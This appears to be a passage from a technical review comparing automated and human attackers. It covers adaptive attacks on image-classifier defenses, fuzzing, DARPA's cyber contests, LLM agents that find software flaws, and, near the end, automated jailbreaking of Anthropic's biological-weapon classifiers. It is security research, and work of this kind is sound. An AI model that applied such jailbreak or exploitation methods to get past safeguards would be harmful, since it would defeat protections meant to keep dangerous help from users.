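That last figure accounts for the largest gain that Yao and colleagues report, and someone had to raise the number of attacks to get it. The second-largest gain also depended on a person choosing to change a setting. One defense with obfuscated gradients kept 63.56% accuracy against A3 under the normal time limit, but 17.70% when the researchers allowed 30 seconds per image. A user who kept the normal limit would have concluded that the defense was fairly strong.

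A3 also benefited somewhat from hindsight, because its components came from published adaptive attacks, some of which had already broken defenses in the test. To check how much this mattered, Yao and colleagues removed the technique known to defeat k-Winners-Take-All. A3 found an alternative that reduced the defense's accuracy to 2.31%, compared with 5.40% for AutoAttack and 0.16% for the best hand-designed attack. So A3 can replace much of an expert's trial and error, but it can't supply a technique missing from its list.

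### Current tools and the defenses that still need their own attack

AutoAttack is still the standard tool, but Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) object in *Adversarial Frontiers* that it tests only one perturbation bound and does not show how close it came to the best possible attack. On ImageNet, changing the bound moved each of ten models at least two places in AutoAttack's ranking.

Their alternative starts with a large pool of attacks and repeatedly adds running time where it helps most, up to a limit the user sets. On 13 models not used to choose the attacks, the resulting sets matched or beat AutoAttack on up to ten under the usual limit on each pixel's change, and on 12 when the limit applied to the overall distance between the images. However, the tool still chooses its attacks before it is run on the defense. Another attack handles cases where one part of the loss dominates the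 gradient and misdirects the search. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that it did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 models.

The clearest recent failures involve *diffusion purifiers*, which add noise to an image and then use an image-generating model to remove the noise along with any perturbation. The best-known one is DiffPure, whose originally reported robust accuracy was 70.64% under AutoAttack with estimated gradients. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) says later tests found such figures too high. Computing an exact gradient takes a lot of memory because the gradient has to pass through every round of noise removal. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) reports that five rounds with a 2-gigabyte model needed up to 25 gigabytes, and that an effective BPDA substitute is hard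 to find.

Researchers now save memory by storing only some intermediate results and recomputing the rest. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) tests a new purifier with a 200-step attack that uses exact gradients and averages over 20 random draws. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) presents a framework that provides exact gradients for purifiers that work in repeated rounds, so the fix can be reused, but only within that family of defenses.

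Even a purpose-built attack may stop too early. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) passed exact gradients through the noise removal and used BPDA only for JPEG compression. Running the attack longer on 20 web-shop pages lowered one purifier's accuracy by another 15 points, though with so few pages the true drop could be from about 3 to 30 points.

Moving an attack to another kind of data takes work too. As of June 2026, *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) found no published adaptive attack breaking the two main diffusion purifiers for text, although similar attacks had broken purifiers for images. The survey calls the text version of the attack straightforward, so the lack of a published break is probably due more to the work not having been done than to the strength of the defenses.

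Some defenses also target the attacker's search directly. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) presents a defense against attackers who see only a classifier's scores and estimate gradients from them. It alters the scores so that the estimates consistently point in a misleading direction. Attackers can cancel random noise by averaging many estimates, but averaging does not remove a consistent bias. The defense outperformed two rival defenses against two adaptive attacks. Because adaptive attacks broke the thirteen defenses examined in 2020, this result is only modest evidence that a third attack would fail.

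Language-model agents that write attack code are a newer way to automate this work. *Claudini* cites tests in which the best agents broke 21% of real defenses.

### Software tools need adapting too

Fuzzers also need preparation, so a fair comparison with hand-built attacks has to count that work. *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* (2025) describes writing fuzz targets, also called harnesses, by hand as tedious work that requires knowledge of the project. A JavaScript engine rejects nearly all random text, so its fuzzer usually needs a grammar that describes valid programs. Router software may run only on the router's own hardware until someone builds an emulator, a program that imitates that hardware.

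This preparation is also only partly automated. *LibLMFuzz* (2025) reports that one tool generated a usable fuzz target 99.8% of the time, but the fuzzing reached only about half of the branches on average. A harness that runs can also be wrong. In an example from *FuzzAgent* (2026), a language model wrote a harness for a video encoder. The harness let the fuzzer choose between two image formats but always reserved memory for the smaller one. For a picture of 16 by 16 pixels, the larger format needs 256 bytes for each color component, but the harness reserved only 64, and the encoder crashed. AddressSanitizer would correctly report a memory error in such a case, but the bug would be in the harness rather than the encoder.

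The objection is therefore right about the amount of work, but the kind of work differs. A harness changes how inputs reach the program, while AFL's mutations, coverage rule and crash test stay the same, so an improvement to AFL helps with every harness already written. Adapting an attack to a learned defense usually means changing the gradient or the loss, and therefore the search itself. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) makes a similar distinction, treating fuzzing as one of the rare cases in security where an attack reduces to a simple search. For most image defenses, the best method was for a person to write code for that defense and let the computer run it.

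Poor preparation is also easier to notice in fuzzing than in attacks on learned defenses. A coverage report lists the code that never ran, so a tester can see what a bad harness missed. A badly adapted attack produces a high robust accuracy. That figure is only an upper bound on the defense's true robust accuracy, but it looks like the result for a strong defense.

Existing attack tools also tend to do badly on published defenses because designers normally keep changing a defense until known attacks fail, and only then publish it. Developers who fuzz their programs also work until the tool stops finding anything, but they do this by fixing bugs. A defense designer can make attacks fail just by blocking the gradient, which leaves the adversarial examples in place for the next attacker.

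## Contests between machines: the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge and later ones

Most of the tools described so far need a person to choose the target, adapt the tool to it or decide what to do with the result. DARPA excluded people from the Cyber Grand Challenge. Each entry was a *cyber reasoning system*, a set of programs that ran on its own bank of computers and had to find, exploit and repair flaws while its opponents did the same.

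The format comes from *capture the flag*, a game in which teams of hackers run identical network services, attack each other's copies and defend their own. *Flags* are secret values that a team steals to prove that an attack worked. In *House Rules*, Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018) explain how they designed the scoring for the machine version. The systems would submit far too much for people to review, so a computer had to check, without expert judgment at any point, whether an attack had worked and whether a repaired service still did its job.

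### A small operating system and new programs

The services ran on DECREE, an operating system that DARPA created for the contest. It had no files and only seven system calls, which let a program stop, send data, receive data, wait, request memory, release memory and get random numbers. Linux has hundreds of system calls, and the designers of the 2012 Mayhem system had to model about 30 of them. Team Shellphish (2017) says in *Cyber Grand Shellphish* that many of its members thought DECREE's simplicity did more than anything else to make the contest possible.

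The organizers had new services written for the contest and gave the systems only the compiled programs. Every service contained at least one planted flaw. The service's author had to supply an attack that demonstrated each planted flaw, and a generator that could produce thousands of tests of normal behavior, with code to check each answer. People therefore solved the oracle problem before the contest by writing a separate oracle for every service.

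### Two kinds of proof

To attack an opponent, a system submitted a *proof of vulnerability*, a program that connected to the opponent's service and tried to exploit it. The organizers' computers ran it and accepted two kinds of success:

- *Control of registers.* The referee chose values for the instruction pointer and one other register. The service had to crash with those values in place. The attacker needed control of at least 20 bits in each register.
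- *Reading secret memory.* Each time a service started, the referee filled a 4,096-byte page of its memory with new random data. The attacker had to report any four consecutive bytes from that page.

Control of the registers represented running the attacker's own code, and reading the page represented stealing secrets, as Heartbleed allowed. Both tests are close to the crisp conditions described earlier. A blind guess at 40 register bits succeeds about once in 1.1 trillion tries. Guessing the secret succeeds about once in a million tries, because the four bytes may come from any of 4,093 positions. One team submitted random guesses whenever it had no real attack, and Price and colleagues report that one of them was right. The rules allowed ten attempts per round on each opponent's copy of each service. Even a team that made a guess with every attempt would have had only about an 8% chance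 of being right once in the whole final.

Since the referee chose the register values only when the proof ran, a system couldn't prepare one fixed input. Mechanical Phish, Shellphish's system, therefore included a constraint solver in each proof. The proof carried the formulas for the exploit and solved them once it received the values.

### The score

In each round, every service earned its owner

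score = 100 × availability × security × evaluation

*Availability* ranged from 0 to 1 and was the lower of two scores, one for functional tests passed and one for time and memory used. A replacement could use 5% more of either without penalty, but beyond that the score fell steeply. *Security* was 1 if any opponent proved a flaw in the service that round, and 2 otherwise. *Evaluation* was 1 + n/6, where n was how many of the six opponents the system successfully attacked through the same service.

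| Situation in one round | Availability | Security | Evaluation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original service, an opponent exploits it, no successful attacks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Original service, nobody exploits it, no successful attacks | 1 | 2 | 1 | 200 |
| Nobody exploits it, successful attacks on two opponents | 1 | 2 | 1.33 | 267 |
| Nobody exploits it, successful attacks on all six | 1 | 2 | 2 | 400 |
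| Service offline while a patch goes in | 0 | 1 or 2 | 1 | 0 |

Installing a patch took the service offline for a round, so a system had to consider whether the repair was worth the lost round. Suppose a service stays in the game for r rounds, and opponents would exploit the original version in k of them. A system that makes no attacks of its own earns 200r − 100k points if it leaves the service alone. If it installs a perfect patch before any attack, it earns 200(r − 1) points. Patching therefore scores higher only when k is greater than 2.

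In the qualifying round of June 2015, the organizers ran their own attacks on every entry, and an unpatched service scored zero. They dropped these attacks for the final because they expected systems to keep replacing their programs, which would soon stop the prepared attacks from working. In the final, a system lost points for a flaw only if an opponent found it.

### How the systems attacked

Shellphish has described its system, Mechanical Phish, in detail and published the code. The system searched for crashes with Driller, which combines a fuzzer and a solver, and the team changed the fuzzer in three ways. The modified fuzzer replaced the services' random numbers with constants, so that the same input always had the same effect. It ended a run if the service tried twice to read past the end of its input, since some services would otherwise have looped forever. It also started each run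 just before the service read its first input, to avoid repeating the setup. Three tools then tried to turn the results into proofs.

1. *PovFuzzer* changed a crashing input one byte at a time and recorded which bytes ended up in the registers. This was fast, but it failed if the program did anything complicated to those bytes first, such as multiplying them.
2. *Rex* followed the crashing input symbolically and kept a formula for every register and memory value. It then tried a list of known exploitation methods and asked the solver for an input that made one of them work.
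3. *Colorguard* looked for leaks that caused no crash. It treated the secret page as unknowns and followed them through to the program's output.

Colorguard needed formulas because a service could alter secret bytes before printing them. If a service adds 7 to each byte, comparing the output directly with the secret page finds no match, but the formula shows that subtracting 7 recovers the secret. This analysis was too slow to run on every input, so Mechanical Phish used it only on inputs that had triggered new behavior during fuzzing.

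The runner-up, Xandra, had a similar design. *A League of Extraordinary Machines* (Davidson, 2017), a set of slides by a team member, shows several versions of AFL supplying crashes to a quick exploit finder and a slower symbolic one. Xandra assigned about 80% of its computing resources to attack. Mayhem also combined fuzzing with symbolic execution, so the three highest-placed systems all relied on these two techniques.

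### The final of August 4, 2016

The seven finalists met in Las Vegas. Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, an archive of the contest data, records 96 rounds in a little over nine hours, with at most 15 services in play in any scored round. The final used 82 services in total, and the systems proved flaws in 20 of them (24%).

*Re* (Auto, 2017), a post to a security mailing list, quotes a message from Chris Eagle, who helped design the scoring. Eagle reported that the systems found unintended flaws in at least five of the 20 services. Most of the flaws were stack overflows. In Eagle's opinion, only one proof legitimately exploited heap corruption, though each service came with memory-management code that the systems had never seen.

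In Shellphish's tally of the results, a flag is one successful attack on one opponent in one round.

| System | Score | Services exploited | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | 270,042 | 11 | 187 |
| Xandra | 262,036 | 4 | 214 |
| Mechanical Phish | 254,452 | 15 | 402 |
| Rubeus | 251,759 | 6 | 265 |
| Galactica | 247,534 | 9 | 392 |
| Jima | 246,437 | 2 | 22 |
| Crspy | 236,248 | 6 | 210 |

The 24% probably understates what the methods could do. Mechanical Phish alone found exploitable crashes in more than 40 programs but produced only 15 exploits. A leftover line of code stopped part of the system from working on any service made of several programs, and the team never fully explained its other scheduling failures.

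Some services re-created famous flaws. Davidson reports that systems found and patched versions of Heartbleed, of the flaw behind the Slammer worm of 2003, and of a flaw in the mail server Sendmail, all in under five minutes. Defenders had taken far longer to deal with the real Heartbleed. However, each contest program was known in advance to contain a flaw, and DECREE programs were much simpler than a full web server.

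### Why Mayhem won after it stopped attacking

Mayhem captured 185 of its 187 flags in the first 49 rounds. According to fuzyll (2016), an independent analyst of the scores, it did nothing for roughly the last 30 rounds because it was taking too long to receive data. It still won by 8,006 points.

By fuzyll's calculation, an entry that never patched or attacked anything would have earned 258,500 points, enough for third place and $750,000. Shellphish estimated 255,678 points, also enough for third, assuming that the idle entry would permanently lose the security bonus on a service once any team had exploited it.

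The scores for each round show that Mayhem built its lead in the first 50 rounds, when it scored 145,014 points, 11,814 more than fuzyll's idle entry. Over the last 46 rounds it scored 125,028, which was 272 fewer than the idle entry. Xandra was 9,544 points behind Mayhem after 50 rounds and made up only 1,538 of them by the end, although it was still attacking and repairing its services.

A team could score well by doing nothing, because opponents never proved a flaw in 62 of the 82 services. On those services, the original program earned 200 points every round if it worked normally. Many teams lost some of these points by patching too much. Shellphish had expected opponents to exploit about 70% of the services, so its system, Mechanical Phish, tried to patch everything. It produced patches for 78 services, then withdrew 17 of them because they broke the service or slowed it down too much.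 It lost about 17,000 points just from the rounds its services spent offline. Shellphish later calculated that the same system would have finished second if it had never patched, and first if it had patched each service only after launching its own attack on it.

Mayhem patched only ten programs. Davidson calculated that Mayhem and Xandra were the only systems that gained more points from their defenses than they lost. Mayhem ranked first on availability but sixth on both security and evaluation. Its victory is therefore decent evidence that it patched selectively and kept its services running, but weak evidence that it was the best attacker.

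The winner's lead was safe, but the order of the other teams was less certain. Availability scores differed by up to 1.6 percentage points between teams running identical, unmodified programs. Shellphish estimated that swapping the luckiest and unluckiest teams' measurements could change a total by 3.2%, more than the gap between second and third place.

### Against human teams

The human capture-the-flag contest at the DEF CON hacker conference began the next day, and its organizers invited Mayhem to play. Mike Walker, who ran the Cyber Grand Challenge, said beforehand that any finish except last place "would be shocking" (DARPA, 2016). Mayhem finished last of 15 teams, with 72,047 points. The winning team had 113,555 and the team just above Mayhem had 73,368.

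LegitBS's *2016 DEF CON CTF Final Scores* (2016) and related announcements by the organizers describe a contest in which human teams competed in the Cyber Grand Challenge format, with DECREE programs instead of the usual variety. Mayhem therefore lost on a simplified system designed for automated competitors. The small gap between Mayhem and the next team is weak evidence of Mayhem's skill, because this scoring format gives many points for keeping services working.

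### What the final left unproved

The simplifications make it hard to predict how the systems would have done on ordinary software. Each service was certain to contain a flaw, so a system never had to decide when to stop searching a program that had none. By default, programs could run code stored on the stack, so the final provided little evidence about attacks on the standard protections of modern computers.

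The services were also very small, which caused problems with the scoring. Price and colleagues wanted to reward repairs of individual flaws over general defenses that only hide them, so they penalized any extra use of time or memory. But in some services, a single additional page of memory could reduce availability to zero. The organizers had therefore padded each program with an unused document and an unnecessary calculation. Teams discovered the padding, removed it, and used the freed time and memory for general defenses.

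Some attacks also exploited how the scoring worked. One team's attacks proved a flaw and then put the opponent's service into an endless loop, using up processor time that the opponent's other services needed. Price and colleagues did not measure whether this changed any scores. Another team added an easy flaw to its own replacement programs. The flaw worked in common analysis tools but could not be reached on the contest's computers, and several opponents wasted attacks on it.

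More important for the comparison with learned defenses, the systems rarely adapted to each other's repairs, although the rules encouraged them to. Every system could download its opponents' patched programs and submit a different attack against each one. But Shellphish considered patched programs too dangerous to analyze fully, because opponents could fill them with code that crashed or slowed its tools. It ran its heavy analysis only on the originals, and knew of no team that did otherwise. Price and colleagues found no evidence that any team had exploited a flaw accidentally introduced by an opponent's patch. Davidson counts just one case of an opponent getting past Xandra's defenses, on one service in one round.

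The final therefore showed that machines could attack new programs without help, but not that they could study a deliberately hardened program and design an attack around its defenses, which is the main difficulty in attacking learned defenses.

### The AI Cyber Challenge, 2023–2025

DARPA's second contest used real software and let the systems call large language models. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the final, for which organizers adapted open-source projects written in C and Java. Among them were the file-transfer tool curl and the network analyzer Wireshark, which has 4.9 million lines of code. Some of the researchers are from Georgia Tech, which was part of the winning team, but the group also had the organizers' records and spoke with all seven finalists.

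The systems received source code this time, and they did not attack each other. A proof of vulnerability was an input that made a project crash or behave abnormally when run through a supplied fuzz target. Such a proof is closer to an OSS-Fuzz finding than to a 2016 proof, which required the system to control a register or read a secret. A patch submitted quickly earned up to six points, and a proof submitted quickly earned up to two. Systems could also assess bug reports from other tools and earn a bonus for correctly matching their own proofs and patches.

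A system lost little for occasional mistakes but a lot for frequent ones. For each project, the organizers multiplied its score by

1 − (1 − r)⁴

where r was the share of its submissions that were accurate. With 90% accuracy it lost 0.01% of its points, with 50% about 6%, and with 40% about 13%. The rule affected the podium: without these penalties, Theori would have finished second instead of third. An idle entry would have scored nothing.

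In August 2025, the seven systems worked for about 143 hours. Each had up to $85,000 in cloud computing and $50,000 in language-model credits. Together they found 54 planted flaws and patched 43. Published percentages of flaws found and patched differ because the organizers later corrected their count of planted flaws.

| | First announcement | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 70 | 63 |
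| Found | 54 (77%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched | 43 (61%) | 43 (68%) |

Carney's slides for the award ceremony, *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, give the lower percentages. The corrected version of DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives the higher ones and explains the change in a note. The systems patched 68% of all planted flaws and 80% of those they found, but the release wrongly describes 68% as the share of *identified* flaws that they patched.

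DARPA also reported that the systems found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 such flaws across ten projects and found that the systems had patched 12 of them. Finding these flaws is better evidence that the systems would be useful outside a contest than finding planted ones.

The contest's best-known figure is its cost of about $152 per successful task. In Carney's slides, a success is a proof, a patch, an assessment of a report or a correct match. Total spending was $359,000, which implies about 2,360 successes. Many of these must have been repeats, since seven systems worked on the same flaws and one of them produced more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw. The cost per distinct flaw was about $6,600 for the 54 planted flaws found, or about $5,000 if the 18 real ones are included. Neither figure includes the cost of building the systems.

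### What the systems added to ordinary fuzzing

Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer on the same projects to judge how hard the flaws were to find, under favorable conditions, with 16 processor cores for each fuzz target. It found 34 of the 63 flaws, including 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. Java inputs often had to follow complicated formats, and several of the flaws caused programs to run out of time or memory, which fuzzers handle poorly.

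The contest systems found 22 flaws that this fuzzer missed. For 15 of them, the systems had been given a recent code change to focus on. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to language models, which could infer from the code what a valid input looks like. One team's system, which added almost nothing but language models to standard fuzzing, still found several of these flaws.

Reliability decided much of the 2025 ranking. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, ahead of Trail of Bits with 219.4. The second- and third-placed systems were competitive early on but stopped working after the third and fourth of seven phases. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system using only basic techniques would have finished in the top three if it had kept running. Stopping did less harm to Mayhem in 2016 because its untouched services kept earning points, whereas a system that stopped in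 2025 earned nothing more.

The patches were harder to check than the proofs. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues gave a working proof of each flaw to two repair agents, one general-purpose and one specialized in security. Two people then reviewed the patches that built correctly, stopped the proof from working and passed the project's tests. They found that 20 of one agent's 53 patches and 26 of the other's 57 were still wrong. Some patches stopped an endless loop by limiting the number of rounds instead of fixing the cause. Another prevented a crash in an image library but gave the edges of pictures the wrong colors, which the library's tests did not detect.

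The contest required a patch to stop every proof of the same flaw that any team or the organizers had supplied, which is a stricter test than stopping a single proof. This helps expose narrow repairs, but nobody attacked the finished patches, so the contest didn't test whether a system could find a way around a new repair.

### The NIPS 2017 contest

Researchers at Google Brain had already organized a machine learning tournament for the 2017 meeting of NIPS, a leading conference in the field. It matched programs that created adversarial images against classifiers meant to resist them. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018), the report on the contest, argues that independent attackers test a defense more realistically than its own designers do.

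The contest ran in four steps, and its final round received 107 defenses and 156 attacks. Ninety-one of the attacks tried to cause any wrong label, and 65 tried to cause a particular one.

1. The organizers split 5,000 secret images into batches of 100 and gave each batch a perturbation bound of 4/255, 8/255, 12/255 or 16/255, chosen at random.
2. Each attack program received the images and the bound, and had 500 seconds per batch to alter them.
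3. The organizers' software moved any altered image that exceeded the bound back within it.
4. Every defense classified the images from every attack. A correct label earned the defense a point, and a wrong label earned the attack one.

The attack programs could not adapt to individual defenses, because they didn't receive the defenses' code or weights and could not send them trial images. Each attack produced one set of altered images, which went to all the defenses. Teams could improve their programs between the three practice rounds, but in the final an attack had to rely on *transfer*, the tendency of images that fool one model to fool others as well. To encourage transfer, the winning attack searched for changes that fooled eight different classifiers at once.

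Letting the attacks adapt to each defense would have required much more computing. If every attack used its full time limit, altering the images once with all 156 attacks would take about 1,080 machine-hours, or about 11 hours on the contest's 100 virtual machines. Running every attack separately against each of the 107 defenses would have taken those machines about 48 days.

The winning defense, from a Tsinghua University team called TsAIL, used a neural network to remove the perturbation before classification. It labelled 95.3% of the attacked images correctly, averaged over all the attacks, but only 11.8% under the attack that was most effective against it. The runner-up scored 92.4% on average and 25.2% in its worst case. The highest worst-case score, 53.6%, came from a defense that finished 24th.

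The average hid the winner's weakness because one effective attack barely changed it. The published points correspond to 145 attacks that ran without failing. If the most effective one leaves 11.8% accuracy and the other 144 leave an average of 95.9%, the overall average is still 95.3%. A real attacker would use the attack that worked. Under AutoAttack's rule, which counts an input as broken if any attack succeeds on it, the winner's accuracy could not have exceeded 11.8%.

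Later attacks designed for white-box access were even more effective. In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini (2018) used existing techniques to reduce the accuracy of the published version of the winning method to zero. The runner-up had used random resizing and padding, a defense whose accuracy Athalye, Carlini and Wagner also reduced to zero.

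These attackers had far more information than the contest's programs did, so their results don't show that the scores were wrong for an attacker who knows nothing about the defense. Kurakin and colleagues note that removing perturbations can work against an attacker who doesn't know about it but fails against one who does. However, the tournament automated only the running of attacks against defenses, while in both later cases people examined the defense and chose an attack to suit it.

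## Language-model agents that read the target

A language-model agent can also examine a defense and choose an attack to suit it, as the people who broke the NIPS winner did. With the right tools, it can open files, write and run code, and act on the result. An agent searching for a flaw typically goes through five steps.

1. It reads the target's source code and, for a learned defense, the paper that describes it.
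2. It forms a hypothesis, such as "nothing checks this length" or "this step blocks the gradient".
3. It writes an input, or an attack program, that should succeed if the hypothesis is right.
4. A separate program runs the test and applies the exploit condition.
5. If the test fails, the agent uses the error messages and measurements to revise its hypothesis.

Reading the source code helps an agent most where a fuzzer gets no signal. An agent can see the password "bad!" in the code, even if the program compares all four bytes at once. Many file formats also contain a checksum, a number calculated from the rest of the file. Random changes nearly always make the checksum wrong, so programs reject the changed files. An agent can recognize the calculation and write a few lines of code to redo it after each change. Reading is less useful against a good hash of an unknown password, because knowing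 how the program computes the hash doesn't reveal the password.

Many of an agent's hypotheses are wrong, and a language model can generate a fluent argument for a wrong one. The check in step 4 filters out the wrong hypotheses without taking up a person's time, as AddressSanitizer did for Mythos Preview's findings.

### BigSleep and Fuzzilli on the V8 engine

Google uses both a fuzzer and an agent to look for flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown vulnerabilities, compared the results of the two for April to September 2026.

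The fuzzer, Fuzzilli, generates and runs JavaScript programs. Groß, Koch and colleagues (2023) presented it in *FUZZILLI* as a way to find flaws in just-in-time compilers, which translate JavaScript into machine instructions while a program runs. The agent, BigSleep, came out of an earlier Google project called Naptime. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Says Its AI Found SQLite Vulnerability That Fuzzing Missed*, the agent found an exploitable memory flaw in the database SQLite that Google's researchers could not find with traditional fuzzing.

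Both tools look for bugs in newly added code. Fuzzilli usually starts testing a change within a few hours. BigSleep runs once a day, with instructions to review the latest changes and write a test case for any bug it finds. Both send their findings to ClusterFuzz, a Google system that does a basic check of each crash and files a report. Groß then counted the reports in three ways.

| What was counted | Fuzzilli | BigSleep |
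|---|---|---|
| All bug reports | 316 | 441 |
| Reports classed as vulnerabilities | 178 | 95 |
| Vulnerabilities that developers acted on | 37 | 45 |

The leading tool differs from row to row. BigSleep's 441 reports included many configuration problems, such as a mechanism for blocking unsafe settings that did not yet work properly. These were real bugs with little effect on security. Fuzzilli's 178 reports included many duplicates. ClusterFuzz filed one report in May and closed it the same day because the test case no longer caused a crash. Another report had probably described the same bug with a slightly different crash signature, so fixing that one resolved both.

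The last row therefore excludes duplicates and intended behavior, and counts only reports that at least one fix refers to. Groß calls the result roughly a tie. A tie is impressive for BigSleep, since Fuzzilli is a specialized tool for JavaScript engines. The comparison doesn't show which tool is cheaper, because Google had not tuned either to find bugs at the lowest cost.

### Why the overlap was 25% or 60%

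The bug reports suggest that the two tools found mostly different vulnerabilities, with an overlap of 25%. If that is a share of all distinct vulnerabilities, the tools found about 16 of the same ones out of 66. In dedicated experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023, the overlap was roughly 60%.

Groß notes that counting bug reports tends to underestimate the overlap between the flaws Fuzzilli and BigSleep can find. One likely reason is that developers can fix a flaw after one tool reports it and before the other runs. For example, if Fuzzilli finds a flaw three hours after a developer introduces it, and the developer fixes it that afternoon, the records will show that only Fuzzilli found it, even if BigSleep would have found it a day later.

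The experiments tested what each tool could find in principle, which avoids this problem. They might instead overestimate the overlap, because BigSleep's language model could have learned about some of the older flaws from published accounts. Even with a 60% overlap, a large share of the vulnerabilities could be found by only one method.

Other work on fuzzing suggests several kinds of flaw that fuzzers are prone to miss:

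- *Flaws that depend on timing.* In a 2023 talk about Fuzzilli, Groß and Smith gave concurrency problems, which arise when parts of a program run at the same time, as an example of bugs that remain hard to find by fuzzing.
- *Flaws in code that the fuzzer has already covered.* Ganguly and Menzies (2025), in *From Coverage to Causes*, point out that fuzzers for JavaScript engines often ignore inputs that trigger a vulnerability but add no coverage.
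- *Flaws that need an unusual configuration.* Google (2024) explains that different settings can make the same lines of code behave differently. In the library cJSON, a fuzz target written by AI exposed a new vulnerability in a function that a human-written target already tested.

An agent that reads the code can notice such flaws without first finding, by chance, an input that triggers them. A fuzzer needs no hypothesis, so it can find a crash caused by a combination of features that looks harmless to a reader, or that no reader would think to try.

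Agents seem to do worse without source code, although no controlled comparison isolates the effect. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* (2026) tests agents on 100 private exercises with flaws in web services, without giving them code or hints. To solve an exercise, an agent must prove four stages of an attack. In November 2026, the best agent, based on Claude Opus 5, solved 22. The low score can't be attributed to the missing code alone, because the flaws differ from those in V8 and the four-stage rule is strict.

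### How AutoAdvExBench was built

AutoAdvExBench, the benchmark in which agents attack image classifiers, is the closest equivalent to the V8 comparison for learned defenses. An agent receives a defense's paper and code and must write a program that produces adversarial examples. Carlini and colleagues collected the defenses in four stages.

1. They gathered 612,495 research papers from the previous ten years, and a simple text classifier picked out just over 10,000 that might concern adversarial machine learning.
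2. A language model, GPT-4o, reduced these to 1,652 possible defenses.
3. The researchers dropped papers without public code, then selected 211 by hand that were certainly defenses and differed enough from each other. Dozens of papers on adversarial training, for example, differ in ways that matter for training but not for an attacker.
4. They tried to run the code. Most of it still didn't work after a few hours, usually because it needed outdated software or lacked instructions.

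This left 46 papers. Some described several defenses and others had more than one implementation, so the benchmark contains 51 real defenses. The researchers added 24 from a Google self-study course, which are known defenses rewritten to be as simple and easy to analyze as possible. Comparing the two groups suggests how much the state of the code matters.

The real defenses have messy code, even though they are the ones that experts managed to run. Only 46 of the 211 selected papers got that far, so an agent that tried to attack every published defense would face much worse code on average. One advantage of research code for an agent is that it is usually far shorter than commercial software.

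### Messy code or missing insight

The agents worked through four steps, each of which produces something a computer can test. The last column shows for how many of the 51 real defenses the best agent in the benchmark's first version completed each step.

| Step | What the agent had to produce | Defenses |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | A working function that runs the defense on an image | 31 |
| Gradient | The slope of the loss for each pixel | 22 |
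| Single-step attack | One change along the gradient that fools the defense | 13 |
| Iterated attack | A stronger attack made of many small changes | 11 |

The agent failed on 40 defenses. It never got 20 of them running in a usable form, and getting a defense running is ordinary software work that comes before any attack. On nine more, it ran the defense but didn't obtain a gradient. This can also be a programming problem, or the defense may contain a step that blocks the gradient. On another nine, the agent had a gradient but couldn't use it to carry out the single-step attack. A lack of insight is a more likely cause of these failures, since obfuscated gradients would produce this result.

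Messy code therefore accounts for at least half of the places where the agent stopped. It may account for less than half of the difficulty, though, because a defense that stopped the agent at the first step could also contain a harder problem later.

The results on the course exercises support the same explanation. In the final version of the benchmark, Carlini and colleagues report that their strongest ensemble of agents broke 87% of the exercises but only 37% of the real defenses, or about 21 of 24 and 19 of 51. Two individual models make the point more clearly:

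| Model | Exercises broken | Real defenses broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |

Opus 4 broke only one more defense than the older model on the exercises, but more than twice as many on real code. If the exercises measure how well a model understands attacks, most of Opus 4's improvement came from handling real code better. The exercises may also involve easier ideas, so cleaner code is probably not the only reason agents scored higher on them. Rewriting the 51 real defenses in clean code and retesting the same agents would show how much of the gap is due to the code.

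Other researchers had already published attacks on some of the real defenses. When Carlini and colleagues gave the agents the relevant attack paper, success rates did not rise significantly. People who know the right idea can usually carry it out, but the agents evidently needed more.

These results are for models from mid-2025, and published scores appear to stop there. The latest model in the logs from Carlini's *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses* is Claude Sonnet 3.7. Models have since become much better at similar work. On ExploitGym, for instance, Mythos Preview obtained about six times as many flags as Opus 4.6. The 37% figure is probably well out of date, especially since so many of the early attempts failed because the models couldn't get code running.

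### Agents against human attackers of language models

For attacks on language models, Rando and colleagues argue that people still find worse failures than automated methods do. The situation with images is the reverse, because gradient attacks there consistently beat anything a person could do by hand. They give several reasons for the difference:

- Text consists of separate tokens, so an attacker can't change it by a tiny amount in the direction of a gradient.
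- Automated methods can't maximize harm directly, so they maximize a substitute, such as the probability that the answer begins with an agreeable phrase.
- Many successful attacks rely on social tactics or long conversations, which are hard to express as an optimization problem, while automated searches tend to produce gibberish.

The evidence they cite for the human advantage dates from 2024. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method that would match or beat all the participants in its bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for finding jailbreaks. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* shows that Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" of succeeding by January 2027. It met the goal on October 6, 2026, with an automated system.

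The test covered eight bounty challenges and three generations of classifiers that block requests related to biological weapons, for a total of 24 combinations. Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* (2026) reports that the system beat the best human submissions from April to September in 23 combinations and matched them in the last. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounty programs had stayed open for weeks or months.

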